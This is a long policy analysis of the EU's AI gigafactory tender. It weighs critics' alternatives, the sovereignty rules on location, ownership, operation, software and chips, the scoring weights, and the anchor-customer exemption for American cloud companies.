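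The same companies may then become customers too. If European users buy too little computing time, an operator will have to lease the rest to whoever can pay for it, and the firms with the greatest need for AI computing include the American cloud companies. Governments would then help pay for computing capacity for the firms whose market power they want to reduce. In September 2026, after reading the tender, Open Future pointed out that services which these customers run for their own users "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty".

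Finally, the critics argue that computing capacity is not neutral, because a centre built to train very large models makes that work easier and leaves less money for anything else. Fabian Ferrari, another participant in the Amsterdam roundtable, argued that the EU was betting on today's dominant type of language model and might shut out smaller systems and other designs. Ferrari also described the project as "a spectacle" that lets politicians say they are doing something about AI. Warso adds that each site commits electricity, water and land for years, a burden that falls on the communities around it.

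Their alternatives differ in scale. Tarkowski proposes an ambitious one, a state-of-the-art European model that is open source and complies with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Computing time would come with conditions that favour open-source development and other uses in the public interest. A new institution would coordinate computing, data, models and training for specialists, because Tarkowski considers the Commission's planned observatory far too weak for the task. Tarkowski would also put more money into DARE, a project led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center to develop European chips with open designs.

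Warso proposes that the EU concentrate its funding on two or three sectors, with enough money in each to influence what companies build. The Commission's strategy for AI adoption has eleven priority sectors, and GenAI4EU, an earlier funding programme, has fourteen. The EU already has suitable instruments. Important Projects of Common European Interest let several governments subsidise a large industrial project together, and European Digital Infrastructure Consortia let them set up a joint body to run digital services. Warso acknowledges that concentrating funding would mean openly picking winners, which is politically difficult.

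The Amsterdam group is more sceptical of size itself. Leevi Saari, the AI Now Institute's fellow for EU policy, suggested a "federated, modular, and open-source European cloud compute system", in which many providers would pool their machines. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou admit that such a network faces serious technical and commercial obstacles. They want public institutions and civil society to decide first which uses of AI serve the public, and then judge access to computing against those goals. They are willing to accept that their alternatives could not compete with the largest cloud companies, because they think the EU should stop trying to. Tarkowski's flagship model would be hard to train this way, so the camp has not yet agreed whether public AI should aim for the frontier.

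The economist Cecilia Rikap made a related case about the earlier AI factories in *Europe Needs an EC-Led AI Plan for the People and the Planet* (2024). Rikap called the accompanying support for AI adoption "scattered grant schemes" and argued for a plan led by the Commission.

### Demand sceptics: computing is not what Europe lacks

Agata Hidalgo of the start-up association France Digitale complained that nobody had seriously asked whether Europe needs gigafactories, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI gigafactories need rethink, says industry*. In the spring of 2026, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, similarly complained that he had found nobody who could explain "what business plan they have for these gigafactories", according to Statement's *EU's €20bn AI Gigafactory Plan Faces Doubts* (2026).

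Researchers at three think tanks have worked out these doubts in detail: Bruegel and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), both in Brussels, and interface in Berlin. Together they make the following case:

1. A very large computing centre pays for itself only if customers use most of it, because its chips lose value quickly whether or not anyone is using them.
2. The customers who can fill such a centre on their own are frontier developers, and Europe has hardly any.
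3. European AI companies are held back more by a shortage of customers, investment and skilled staff than by a shortage of chips.
4. Most of the economic gain from AI will come from using it, often through small specialised models that need far less computing.

Bertin Martens's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (Bruegel, October 2024) compared the EU's public supercomputers with one of Meta's computing projects, at a time when the Commission was planning only AI factories. Meta's project reportedly had 600,000 Nvidia chips at more than $30,000 each, or $18 billion for the chips alone. EuroHPC's budget for 2021 to 2027 was €7 billion. Bringing all nine of its supercomputers at the time up to the level of Meta's project would have cost $162 billion. Martens also expected each generation of chips to be out of date within a year.

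Martens argues that a European start-up would struggle to earn back the cost of a frontier model even if its chips were free. Microsoft can add AI to office software that companies already buy, and Google can add it to search and advertising. A start-up without such a business has to find customers from scratch or form a partnership with a company that already has them, which is usually American. Large cloud services and venture capital are also scarcer in Europe. Martens calls these "complementary inputs" and says that they have to grow organically. More computers would not supply them, and subsidies might distort existing markets.

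Martens also estimated how large a market frontier AI needs. Suppose that technology companies account for 10% of the economy, that they invest €1 trillion a year in AI and that this makes the other 90% of the economy 3% more productive. Total output then rises by 2.7%. If the companies capture half of the gain, their return is 1.35% of GDP, so they break even only if GDP is at least about €74 trillion (Martens gives €72 trillion), roughly four times the size of the EU economy. On these assumptions, Europe's own market is too small to sustain a separate frontier industry, and Europe would have to subsidise one permanently to be independent.

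Martens would rather have Europe "prosper below the frontier". A hospital or a machine manufacturer seldom needs the most capable model. It can adapt an existing model, often free to download, with its own data at a small fraction of the original training cost. Under this approach, governments would help venture capital grow, remove uncertainty from the AI Act and let European start-ups work with American technology companies. Martens acknowledges that Europe would remain partly dependent on American models, but considers the risk limited as long as many models are openly available.

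The interface report, which Sieker wrote with Julia Hess, examines demand for the gigafactories themselves. It describes two ways to keep a large computing centre busy. An operator can sign up one or two frontier developers as anchor customers, which is how companies have filled many of the largest American sites, or it can serve many smaller customers, such as manufacturers, start-ups and universities. Sieker and Hess considered the first model unlikely to work because Mistral was Europe's only leading AI developer and was already arranging capacity elsewhere.

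They think the second is possible, but that a gigafactory would then no longer exist mainly to train frontier models. It would also compete with neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, often cheaply and by the hour. Several neoclouds are European, so a gigafactory could not rely on sovereignty to win customers. Sieker therefore recommends that gigafactories compete on services, by offering help for new users, ready-made software and continuing technical support. Governments could also fill part of the capacity by reserving it for public AI models or for a few industries, such as carmaking in Germany or health care in Spain.

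EuroHPC has since adopted some of this advice. It asks bidders for evidence of customers, such as letters of intent, as the report recommended, and about half of its first purchases are for finished services. Even so, Hess (2026) wrote in a March 2026 presentation that there was "no agreement on the purpose" of the gigafactories. Hess would "start small" and add capacity as users appear, according to Science|Business' *Trio of reports say EU betting too heavily on generative AI*.

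Kyosovska and Renda (2025), researchers at CEPS, are more doubtful about both the technology and the demand. In *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories*, they warn that the sites could become "cathedrals in the desert", impressive buildings with few users. They compared the locations of the first 13 AI factories with data on patents, research, start-up investment and job vacancies, and found that most were outside Europe's main AI centres. Only the sites in Sweden and Finland had electricity prices comparable to those in the US and China. They fear that the EU will again spread sites among member states for political balance.

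They also point out that only 13.5% of European enterprises reported using AI in 2024, against an EU target of 75% by 2030. They argue that extra computing will not make the wider economy more competitive unless that gap narrows. Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, similarly argues that if more European companies used AI, European suppliers could develop to serve them.

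For the longer term, Kyosovska and Renda recommend a strategy they call BABE, which means to "Buy American" now while gradually learning to "Build European". They propose buying chips from several suppliers, requiring open software on publicly funded machines and developing closer ties with South Korea and Japan, which make most of the memory chips that AI needs. They also propose a large research programme on alternatives to today's generative AI. One is neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learning from data with explicit rules, so its reasoning is easier to trace. Another is neuromorphic computing, which uses chips modelled on nerve cells to save energy. The European Parliament's research service has raised similar concerns about the EU's focus on generative AI. In response, Regnier said that the EU was "not only investing in generative AI" and pointed to a possible research mission on next-generation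 AI from 2028.

The demand sceptics share some views with the critics of corporate power. Kyosovska and Renda want part of each gigafactory reserved for open models, because otherwise public investment "may end up enforcing dependence on a limited group of actors". Sieker co-wrote both the interface report and the brief on public AI. But demand sceptics would first wait for users before building on this scale, even under full public ownership.

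The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, reported on the Commission's AI policy in May 2024, before the gigafactory plan, so its findings bear on this debate only indirectly. Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission's AI policy* reports that the auditors found poor coordination, weak monitoring of projects and a lack of investment with "a defined and quantified goal". heise online's *EU Court of Auditors* adds that they considered the EU's investment targets outdated and vague. Their criticism resembles the sceptics' demand for a clear purpose and measurable results, though they did not argue that Europe had too few users for large computing centres.

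### A CERN for AI: one institution with one mission

At CERN, European countries pool their money to build particle accelerators that none of them could afford alone. Politicians and researchers have used the phrase "CERN for AI" for several different ideas. Some early proposals were about using AI in science. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, recommended an AI incubator modelled on CERN in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. Von der Leyen compared the gigafactories to CERN.

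The most detailed version comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank formerly called the International Center for Future Generations. It wants a public institution that would build advanced AI models itself, which is different from renting out computing time. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) made the original proposal, which SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness* dates to 4 September 2024. A later report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), described how the institution could work.

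The case has four premises:

1. AI will continue to improve quickly, and the most advanced systems will have large effects on economic growth and security.
2. A region that cannot build such systems will have little influence over how others build them.
3. Building them takes computing power, money and talented people in one organisation. Dividing the same resources among many projects does not produce the same result.
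4. A public institution can be given a mission that commercial developers lack, including research into making AI trustworthy and safe.

Juijn and colleagues devote much of their introduction to the pace of AI progress and conclude that its end "is not in sight". They disagree most sharply on this point with CEPS, whose researchers doubt that larger generative models will justify their cost. If AI systems become far more capable, being a few years behind could matter much more than it did with earlier software.

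The argument about influence appears in the original report's subtitle, "The EU's seat at the table". *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by Reddel and Pataki, cites Draghi's warning that Europe could become "totally dependent on AI models designed and developed abroad". The EU can regulate models sold on its market, but on this view a government without its own frontier developer has less to offer when others negotiate about the technology.

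The proposal differs most from the tender in how concentrated it is. In a summary of the original report, Pataki, Reddel and colleagues call for "a single, focused effort" to develop world-class, trustworthy models. They wrote before EuroHPC designed the seven-site tender, but their reasoning applies to it directly. At the tender's minimum sizes, even a large gigafactory would have only a sixth of the total capacity, commercial customers would use most of that, and no single team would be in charge of turning the capacity into a model.

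The Future Society, a think tank that wants to improve the gigafactories and proposes its own design changes, supports the concern about their size. Its paper *Future-Proofing EU AI Gigafactories* estimates that the largest foreign data centres could have about 50 times the computing capacity of each gigafactory when the first ones open, and 200 times by 2030.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a new institution under the ultimate control of its member countries, with boards to advise them. The founding members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted research partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Different tiers of membership would let other countries join later without giving them access to sensitive technology.

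The Centre recommends a joint undertaking under Article 187 of the EU's founding treaty as the legal form. EuroHPC already has this form, so the EU would not have to invent a new one. A legal study that the Centre commissioned from The Good Lobby, a non-profit, found that a joint undertaking would be publicly accountable and still free enough to work like a technology start-up.

Pataki and Reddel, in *EU needs a CERN moment*, put the cost of the Centre at €30–35 billion, close to the €30 billion in public and private money that the Commission hopes to raise through the tender. The Commission would divide that money among seven privately run businesses, each with its own customers. The Centre would be a single organisation that hires the researchers, owns or controls the computers and decides what to train.

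The Centre for Future Generations also has an answer to those who would start with adoption. Its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* argues that slow uptake in science "reflects a deeper issue: Europe's lack of domestic trustworthy AI capabilities". On this view, researchers would use AI more readily if they could trust European systems. The demand sceptics instead expect more use to lead to more European suppliers.

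When von der Leyen announced the gigafactories, the Centre's Max Reddel called the amount of money "very promising" but had reservations, according to Research Professional News' *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* (2025). Kimmo Koski, who ran Finland's national computing centre, was more cautious, saying that EuroHPC already offered a good foundation and that the EU should first "make the most of what we already have in place".

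One of the idea's originators, who co-wrote a "CERN for AI" proposal, said in a comment on the newsletter Silicon Continent that they no longer favoured a publicly funded attempt to compete with the leading AI companies. The commenter still thought Europe should build more computing capacity, and doubted that it could rely on open models because independent tests suggested these were falling further behind.

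### The facts in dispute

Evidence cannot settle every part of this argument. Martens would accept some dependence on American companies in return for cheaper AI, while von der Leyen treats independence as a goal in its own right. Advocates of public AI want democratic control even where a private operator might be more efficient. But each camp also makes claims about how the world works, and on six questions those claims conflict:

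- Does it protect European users to have the computers in Europe, under an EU-controlled operator, if the chips and much of the software remain American? The Commission believes that it does, at least against interference with data. Open Future doubts that contracts can make up for dependence on the technology itself.
- Who will buy the computing time that governments do not? The Commission expects European demand to grow after an initial period in which foreign customers may help. Public AI advocates fear that the largest American companies will remain the main customers, and the demand sceptics that nobody will buy enough.
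- Is a public purchase contract enough to make investors pay for the rest? The Commission's plan depends on it. The sceptics think that a guaranteed minority of sales cannot rescue a business without other customers.
- What is holding European AI developers back? The Commission and the Centre for Future Generations put more weight on computing power than Bruegel does, which points to missing customers, capital and cloud services.
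- How much computing power does a competitive frontier model require, and does it have to be in one place and under one team? If several smaller sites are sufficient, the case for a single institution becomes much weaker. If they are not, the gigafactories may be useful to European industry without ever producing a frontier developer.
- Would a European frontier developer make AI safer, by giving public authorities expertise and influence, or would it add another competitor to a race that is already moving too fast?

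## Whether the plan reduces dependence on US firms

A European company that rents AI computing from an American cloud provider depends on the United States in several ways. The provider is subject to American law even if its data centre is in Frankfurt. It controls the administrator accounts and much of the software, and most of its chips are American designs. Moving to a gigafactory would end some of these dependencies but not all of them.

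*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three levels of control over AI computing: where a data centre is located, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the company that supplies its accelerators. A country can have control at one level and none at another. The gigafactory tender also has rules on two further levels, who runs the machines and whose software they use.

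EuroHPC JU defines sovereignty as the EU's ability to master key technologies and to keep autonomous control and oversight of the gigafactory. Its rules do much more to keep the gigafactory under EU control than to help the EU master the technologies.

| Layer | What EuroHPC asks for | Condition or points | Dependence that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and law | A site in an EU member state, with operating data kept in the EU | Location is a condition; data protection affects the score | US laws that reach American companies involved in the site |
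| Ownership | A coordinator under EU control | Condition | American co-owners and lenders |
| Operation | Core work in the EU by the consortium's own staff, with no subcontracting to entities outside the EU | The subcontracting ban is a condition; the rest affects the score | A European subsidiary of an American company as host |
| Software | European-controlled cloud and AI software by year four | Points | American cloud software until then, and chip makers' software afterwards |
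| Chips | European chips if the bidder thinks they are ready | Points | Nearly all accelerators |

### The site and the law that applies to it

A gigafactory bid is eligible only if the site is in an EU member state and the company that hosts and operates it is established in one. A bid for a site in Norway or the United Kingdom could not win a contract, although both countries belong to EuroHPC.

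The operator must also store and process the site's core operating data only inside the EU, under the jurisdiction of a member state. This data includes logs, metadata and telemetry (performance data that machines send automatically). The specifications list these rules as minimum requirements, but evaluators assess them through scoring rather than in the eligibility check.

One passage is weaker than the others because it only requires bidders to keep data out of reach of courts and security agencies in "ineligible" third countries. The United States is on the tender's list of eligible countries, so the passage, read literally, does not cover American authorities. Elsewhere the specifications refer to non-EU laws in general, which would include American ones, so a bidder and an evaluator could reasonably disagree about which standard applies.

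The main American law in this debate is the CLOUD Act of 2018. It lets US authorities with a valid warrant or order demand data from a provider under US jurisdiction if the provider has possession, custody or control of it, wherever the data is stored. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that the company could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He added that this had not happened so far.

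EuroHPC wants gigafactories to be "immune" from unauthorised access under foreign laws, but a contract cannot exempt an American company from American law. If a US court orders the company to hand over data and EU law forbids it, the company has to break one of the two. The risk therefore depends on who holds the data:

- A European operator with no business in the United States is largely out of reach.
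- A European operator with American subsidiaries is less safe, because US courts can claim jurisdiction over foreign companies that do enough business there.
- An American company that administers part of the site, or owns the firm that does, is the most exposed.

Encryption can reduce the risk. If customers hold the keys, an operator can hand over only unreadable data. Evaluators look at how bidders manage keys and whether they offer separate environments, with their own keys and monitoring, for sensitive users such as hospitals and banks. But a machine normally has to decrypt data to compute with it, which exposes it unless the chip supports confidential computing, a hardware feature that shields data during processing. Evaluators check for this too, although the companies that build it into their chips are mostly American.

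### Who owns and controls the consortium

The coordinator leads the project and signs the contracts for the whole consortium. Entities or citizens of EU member states must effectively control the coordinator. Under EuroHPC JU's definition, a foreign owner has control if it can decisively influence strategic decisions, whether through shares, veto rights, board seats, loans or commercial ties. Reviewers trace ownership through every layer of companies and identify everyone who ultimately holds 5% or more.

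Suppose a French company owns 70% of a coordinator and an American fund owns 30%, and the coordinator's statutes require a 75% majority to approve the budget. Under EuroHPC's guidance, the coordinator would count as non-EU controlled because the American fund could block the budget. If a simple majority were enough and the fund had no other special rights, the coordinator should count as EU controlled.

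The test also covers suppliers and customers. A long-term supply or purchase agreement can amount to control if it lets a foreign company determine the coordinator's commercial strategy. A coordinator that depended on one American chip maker or one large cloud customer could in principle fail for this reason. But reviewers rely on what the coordinator declares about such links, and consider the links only where necessary and together with other factors.

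Coordinators declare their status when they bid, and a specialised EU service checks the documents of those whose bids pass evaluation. If a foreign company later takes over a coordinator, EuroHPC may have to terminate the contract.

This test is strict, but only the coordinator has to pass it. When bidders set up a project company, the coordinator can be that company or one of its shareholders. The eligibility rules do not cap foreign shareholdings in the project company, so a European utility with a small stake could coordinate a project owned mostly by foreign investors, provided the utility had real decision-making power.

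The other participants can come from 64 countries and territories, 37 of them outside the EU. A country qualifies in one of four ways:

- It takes part in EuroHPC.
- It is associated with the EU's Horizon Europe and Digital Europe programmes.
- It belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies.
- It has a suitable cooperation agreement, such as a digital partnership with the EU or membership of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for AI.

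The United States is on the list of eligible countries because it is an OECD member. India, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are also on it, but China and Taiwan are not. The list applies to consortium members, named subcontractors and any other company whose resources a bidder needs to meet the entry requirements.

EuroHPC says it is open to non-EU participants because what it takes to set up and run a gigafactory "might not be fully available in the EU market". Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) described the aim as attracting capital. The list does little to reduce dependence on the United States, because it excludes Chinese companies but admits those from the US, the country on which Europe depends most, on the same terms as companies from any other partner.

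Bidders must also report money they have received from non-EU governments, and so must any main supplier that accounts for more than 20% of a bid's value. The rule is meant to detect unfair subsidies, so it does not prevent a supplier that receives no such money from dominating a project.

### Who runs the machines

European ownership offers little protection if outsiders hold the administrator accounts, because an administrator can copy data or shut a system down. EuroHPC JU therefore expects the host's or coordinator's own qualified staff to do the critical work inside the EU, including system administration, maintenance, data handling and recovery after a failure. Bidders may not subcontract core technical operations or data processing to entities established outside the EU. They may give other tasks to foreign firms if they show that the EU keeps control of the site.

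The ban depends on where a company is established, not on who owns it. The Irish or German subsidiary of an American cloud company is established in the EU, so the wording does not exclude it as a subcontractor. The wording also does not exclude it as the host, since EuroHPC requires an ownership declaration only from the coordinator. Staff on temporary transfer from a non-EU company in the same group do not count as subcontractors, so an American parent could send its own engineers to work at the site.

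Evaluators could still mark such a bid down, because they score how well a consortium keeps core operations under EU oversight. The coordinator would also share legal responsibility for operating the site. But these safeguards depend on the evaluators' judgement and the coordinator's strength. A rule based on the host's ownership would be simpler to enforce.

A gigafactory would change most for users in who operates the computers, provided its host is European in practice as well as on paper. A hospital that moved there from an American cloud would no longer depend on an American company to keep its account open, and no American administrator would have routine access to its records. The hospital could lose this benefit if it rented from a global cloud company inside the gigafactory, because EuroHPC exempts the services that such companies provide as gigafactory customers from some of the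 sovereignty rules.

### European software by year four

The software between the chips and the user assigns jobs to machines, manages storage and helps developers train and run models. EuroHPC JU expects each consortium to introduce a "European-based and controlled" set of cloud and AI software by the fourth year after its site opens. The set should use open-source software as far as possible, where this meets performance and market requirements.

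Bidders must include a credible plan for the change, but the finished software is less strictly required. The specifications call it an "elective development" in one place. Evaluators award points for it and can give higher scores to consortia that introduce it early.

The deadline also falls late in the public contract. Under EuroHPC's timetable, construction begins in 2027. A consortium that signed that year and used its full 18 months would open its site between mid-2028 and mid-2029, so its European software would be due in 2032 or 2033. The first public purchases end five years after opening, so public users could be using American cloud software for up to four of those years.

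Even if the new software is ready on time, it would not replace all the existing software. EuroHPC suggests that it could allocate computing resources and provide tools for developing and managing models. These functions sit on top of the chip maker's proprietary software, such as Nvidia's CUDA. If developers have tuned their code to that software, a European job scheduler will not make the code easier to move to another maker's chips.

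The American origin of software matters less when the code is open. Evaluators will look for ready-made environments with tools such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which began at Meta and Google. Anyone may copy, change and run them without either company's permission, and both tools work on chips from more than one maker. A gigafactory could reduce its dependence considerably by using open tools like these, even if few came from Europe.

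### Chips, trade and export controls

Bidders do not have to use European chips. EuroHPC JU encourages them to consider doing so by the second phase, but it sets no minimum share and lets each consortium judge whether the chips are mature and competitive enough. It refers to "European-designed" chips, which could be made in Asia. When the tender opened, Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the gigafactories' chips would still come from America.

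The tender gives performance scores for 11 accelerators, all from US firms: eight from Nvidia, two from AMD and one from Google. Bidders can propose others if they calculate a score from the manufacturer's official data.

A consortium that relied mainly on slower European chips could be eliminated. Standard speed tests are worth 15 points, and a bid needs at least 10 of them to stay in the competition. The best result in each test gets full marks, and the others get points in proportion. A bid that averaged less than two-thirds of the best results in its lot would therefore fail, whatever its score for sovereignty. EuroHPC allows a mix of chips, so the safer option is to add a few European ones to a mostly American machine.

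The Commission has made access to American chips easier. It says its letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm follow up on the EU–US trade deal and are meant to give consortia "seamless access" to hardware. A letter of intent is usually a statement of plans, not an order. Having three possible suppliers gives a consortium some bargaining power over Nvidia, although the tender's list includes no Qualcomm product. All three companies are American, so the letters offer little protection against a decision by the US government.

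In the joint statement on the trade deal, from August 2025, the EU declared that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. That was about €34 billion at the time, more than the gigafactories are likely to need:

€5 billion of EU purchases ÷ 0.17 = €29 billion of computing equipment

This is the minimum that all seven sites would have to spend to receive the full EU contribution over both phases, and it includes storage, networking and cooling as well as chips. For the first phase, the only one with firm funding, the same calculation gives €5.9 billion. Other data centres would have to buy most of the $40 billion in chips, and the EU cannot order private companies to do so. The $40 billion figure is better understood as a political promise than as a purchasing plan. Even so, it commits the EU to buying more American chips while it tries to depend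 less on them.

Export controls are Washington's most direct way to affect a gigafactory. The US Commerce Department can require a licence to ship advanced chips to a given country or customer. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including those made for Nvidia in Taiwan. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have given ten EU member states nearly free access to AI chips and limited sales to the other 17. EU countries had no vote on the rule, which the Trump administration dropped in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

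New US export controls would most harm a gigafactory's expansion, because at the minimum sizes 63% of the planned capacity arrives in the second phase, several years after the consortia choose their first suppliers. EuroHPC JU asks bidders to plan for export controls and to name viable alternatives. Bidders could turn to AMD if Nvidia runs short of chips, but not if the US government restricts exports of advanced chips from both companies.

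The US government currently has good reasons not to restrict chip exports to Europe. It wants Europe to buy American technology, as the trade deal makes clear, and restrictions would reduce US companies' sales. Running Nvidia chips in a European gigafactory would also leave Europe less vulnerable to sudden pressure than renting the same chips from an American cloud company. A provider can suspend a cloud account in minutes, while installed chips keep working after a new export rule takes effect. The gigafactory's operator would lose access to newer chips, spare parts and perhaps some technical support, but it would have time to react.

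### How much sovereignty counts in the ranking

In the potential impact section of the evaluation, 60 of the 100 points are for "EU added value", which includes strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty. That section makes up 20% of the quality score, and the quality score makes up half of the final score:

0.6 × 20% = 12% of the quality score

12% × 0.5 = 6% of the final score

These 60 points cover European chips as well as the software plan, EU control of operations, data protection and the use of results from EU-funded research. EuroHPC JU does not specify how many points each is worth. A bid needs at least 35 of the 60 points, so a consortium cannot ignore these criteria altogether.

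Sovereignty also affects three parts of the technical evaluation:

| Part of the evaluation | Points | Share of quality score | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU added value, including sovereignty | 60 | 12% | 6% |
| Quality of service, including security | 15 | 6% | 3% |
| Objectives and technical quality | 8 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Supply chain security | 8 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Total | | 24.4% | 12.2% |

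The total overstates how much sovereignty counts in these four parts, because most of them also reward other things, such as good user support or a sound technical design. Under supply chain security, a consortium can even gain points for letters of intent with global chip suppliers, which make delivery more reliable but do not reduce dependence. Sovereignty also comes up briefly elsewhere, for example in the assessment of a bid's wider economic impact and of its services to public users.

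Price counts for 25% of the final score, so it can easily outweigh sovereignty. Between a bid that barely passes on EU added value and one that gets full marks, the difference is 25 points in that part of the evaluation. In the final score, it shrinks to 2.5 points:

25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5

A competitor with the lowest price would make up those 2.5 points by charging 10% less. If European chips or software raised a consortium's price by more than about 11%, it would lose more points on price than it could gain on sovereignty. For a bid that already had 50 of the 60 points, the limit would be about 4%. The calculation leaves out the other parts of the evaluation, where a bid with slower chips would probably lose points too.

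### Gradual change or stricter selection

The Commission answers such criticism by arguing that dependence can fall in stages. EuroHPC JU calls this a "strategic transition", in which cloud companies help a site open early, and European software, more European customers and possibly European chips follow.

There is a good case for starting with American chips. A gigafactory built only with European technology would be slower and more expensive today, if anyone could build it. Its intended users would probably stay with American cloud companies and remain dependent on US firms at every layer. A site with American chips and a European operator could at least give European software companies a large customer.

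But the later stages are the least certain. Bidders decide for themselves whether European chips are ready. EuroHPC can enforce their promises mainly by refusing to start the second phase for a consortium that has not met its contractual objectives. If the next EU budget provides no money for that phase, EuroHPC will not be able to use this penalty against a consortium that has fallen behind on European software.

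The European AI Forum asked EuroHPC to reject consortia dominated by non-European cloud giants, and pointed out that the amended regulation already provides a legal basis for this. Article 12b(3) requires restrictions or exclusion when participation by companies from outside EuroHPC's member countries would go against the EU's strategic interests. The Forum also wanted EuroHPC to check every consortium for "structural dependencies" on such companies.

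The final rules meet these requests only in part. They bar foreign companies from controlling the coordinator and require the Public Governance Body to approve certain agreements with foreign users. But the eligibility check includes no general test of whether a foreign cloud company dominates the consortium as a whole.

Stricter rules would exclude investors and experienced operators from a tender that had still received no bids in October, according to Economía Digital. The lack of bids is weak evidence of a shortage of bidders, since large bidders often wait until the deadline and governments were still arranging their budgets. However, EuroHPC could close the largest gap in the rules without excluding American investors or suppliers by applying the coordinator's ownership test to the host as well, so that the company running the machines was also under European control. The deadline for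 the larger sites has already passed, so evaluators would have to address the problem there through their scores.

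## Whether the plan spreads or reinforces market power

A company has market power if it can raise prices or dictate terms without losing many customers. A gigafactory with a European owner and operator could still add to the power of a few large firms, for example by renting most of its chips to one of them. The plan affects the markets for the chips a gigafactory buys, the cloud services it sells, and the AI models people build or use there.

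### The European cloud market

Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the European cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). The market grew sixfold between 2017 and 2024, to €61 billion. European providers more than tripled their revenue in that time, but their share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has barely moved since. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the two largest European providers, have 2% each. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) puts the share of three US companies in the EU market at 65%.

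The AI boom has not reduced this concentration. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* puts the three companies' share of worldwide spending at 63% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61% two years earlier. Neoclouds also gained a little, so smaller, older providers must have lost share. Synergy's analysts expect European companies to remain niche providers of sovereign services, according to TelecomTV's *Europe’s cloud players are minnows on their home turf*.

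The Commission is more hopeful. In June 2026 it proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand Europe's data centres and support European providers. The Commission's accompanying *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) suggests that AI could still change competitive positions, especially in industry-specific services, where providers benefit from being close to their customers.

The gigafactories are too small to change overall market shares much. If the seven sites rented out all 220,000 H100-equivalents required in phase 1 around the clock, at an illustrative €2 per hour each, they would earn €3.9 billion a year. The impact assessment cites an estimate that the European cloud market will exceed €200 billion by 2028, so the gigafactories would have about 2% of it. With 600,000 H100-equivalents in phase 2, they would earn €10.5 billion a year, or about 5% of a market of that size. They would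 have a larger effect on the narrower business of renting out AI chips, where control of the capacity matters a great deal.

### The anchor-customer exemption

EuroHPC lets consortia sign up "global service providers and international industrial partners (e.g. hyperscalers)" as anchor customers. These customers may run their share of the capacity themselves, and the services they sell from it fall outside the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the gigafactory.

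Suppose a consortium opens a large site with 40,000 H100-equivalents and rents half of them to an American cloud company for five years:

- The cloud company gets its own section of the machine. It can run that section with its own software and sell services to its own customers at its own prices.
- It is responsible for how it handles those customers' data. EU data protection law still applies, but EuroHPC's rule that data must stay in the EU does not.
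- The consortium still runs the building and the underlying infrastructure, and it must prevent data from leaking out at that level.

With 20,000 H100-equivalents, this company would be more than four times as large a customer as the EU and the participating governments together. Their €400 million would pay for about 4,600 H100-equivalents at €2 an hour each. The operator would depend much more on the company than on its public customers, which would give the company more bargaining power than they have.

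The wording leaves some doubt about how far the exemption goes. EuroHPC JU writes in one passage that the anchor customers and their services "may not be subject" to the sovereignty conditions, and in a later one that the services "are not subject" to them. A consortium could read the first as permission that depends on its contract and the second as a blanket exemption.

Renting capacity to a hyperscaler also appears to help a consortium in the tender. EuroHPC counts all the chips at a site, including those an anchor customer uses, towards the minimum size and the points for scale. The ceiling on EU purchases is 17% of the cost of the site's whole computing infrastructure, so equipment that a consortium buys to serve a hyperscaler could increase the public money it can receive.

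### The limits on anchor customers

A hyperscaler that rents part of a gigafactory is still screened like every other user, and the Public Governance Body can approve or refuse sensitive agreements with non-EU companies.

Screening is mainly a security measure. It can keep out a sanctioned company or a front for a foreign intelligence service, but a well-known cloud provider would normally pass, however large its market share. The approval power is more promising, because a government could ask the body to refuse a lease covering most of a site on the grounds that it threatens the EU's autonomy. But if the consortium had already planned its finances around that customer, refusal could leave the site without enough income, so governments would have to raise the issue early.

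The other safeguard is that a bidder relying on a few large customers must present a plan for attracting more European ones. Each consortium proposes its own limits, targets and deadline. EuroHPC JU does not set a maximum share for any one customer, a minimum share for European users or a common deadline.

The plan for new customers is part of the score for business model and market strategy, which is worth 25 of the 100 points for financial feasibility:

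25% × 40% × 50% = 5% of the final score

Those 25 points also cover market analysis, pricing and evidence of early customers. A letter of intent from a hyperscaler counts as such evidence "to a reasonable extent", if the bidder balances it with a plan to diversify. Signing a large American customer can therefore strengthen a bid, even though it creates a dependence that the bidder must promise to reduce. Evaluators also consider dependence on a few customers under risk management, which accounts for 2% of the final score.

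A consortium could keep its promise by expanding the site, without taking any capacity away from the first customer. If a hyperscaler rented 30,000 of the first 40,000 H100-equivalents at a large site, it would have 75% of the capacity. If the operator then expanded the site to 100,000 and sold all the new capacity to other customers, the hyperscaler's share would fall to 30%. But the EU has no firm budget for this second phase, and without it the operator might have to wait for the lease to end before it could reduce the hyperscaler's share.

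### Why operators look for large tenants

Open Future sees the exemption as a sign that European demand may not be enough to make the sites viable at first. It points out that bidders can show demand with letters of intent and early contracts from non-European companies.

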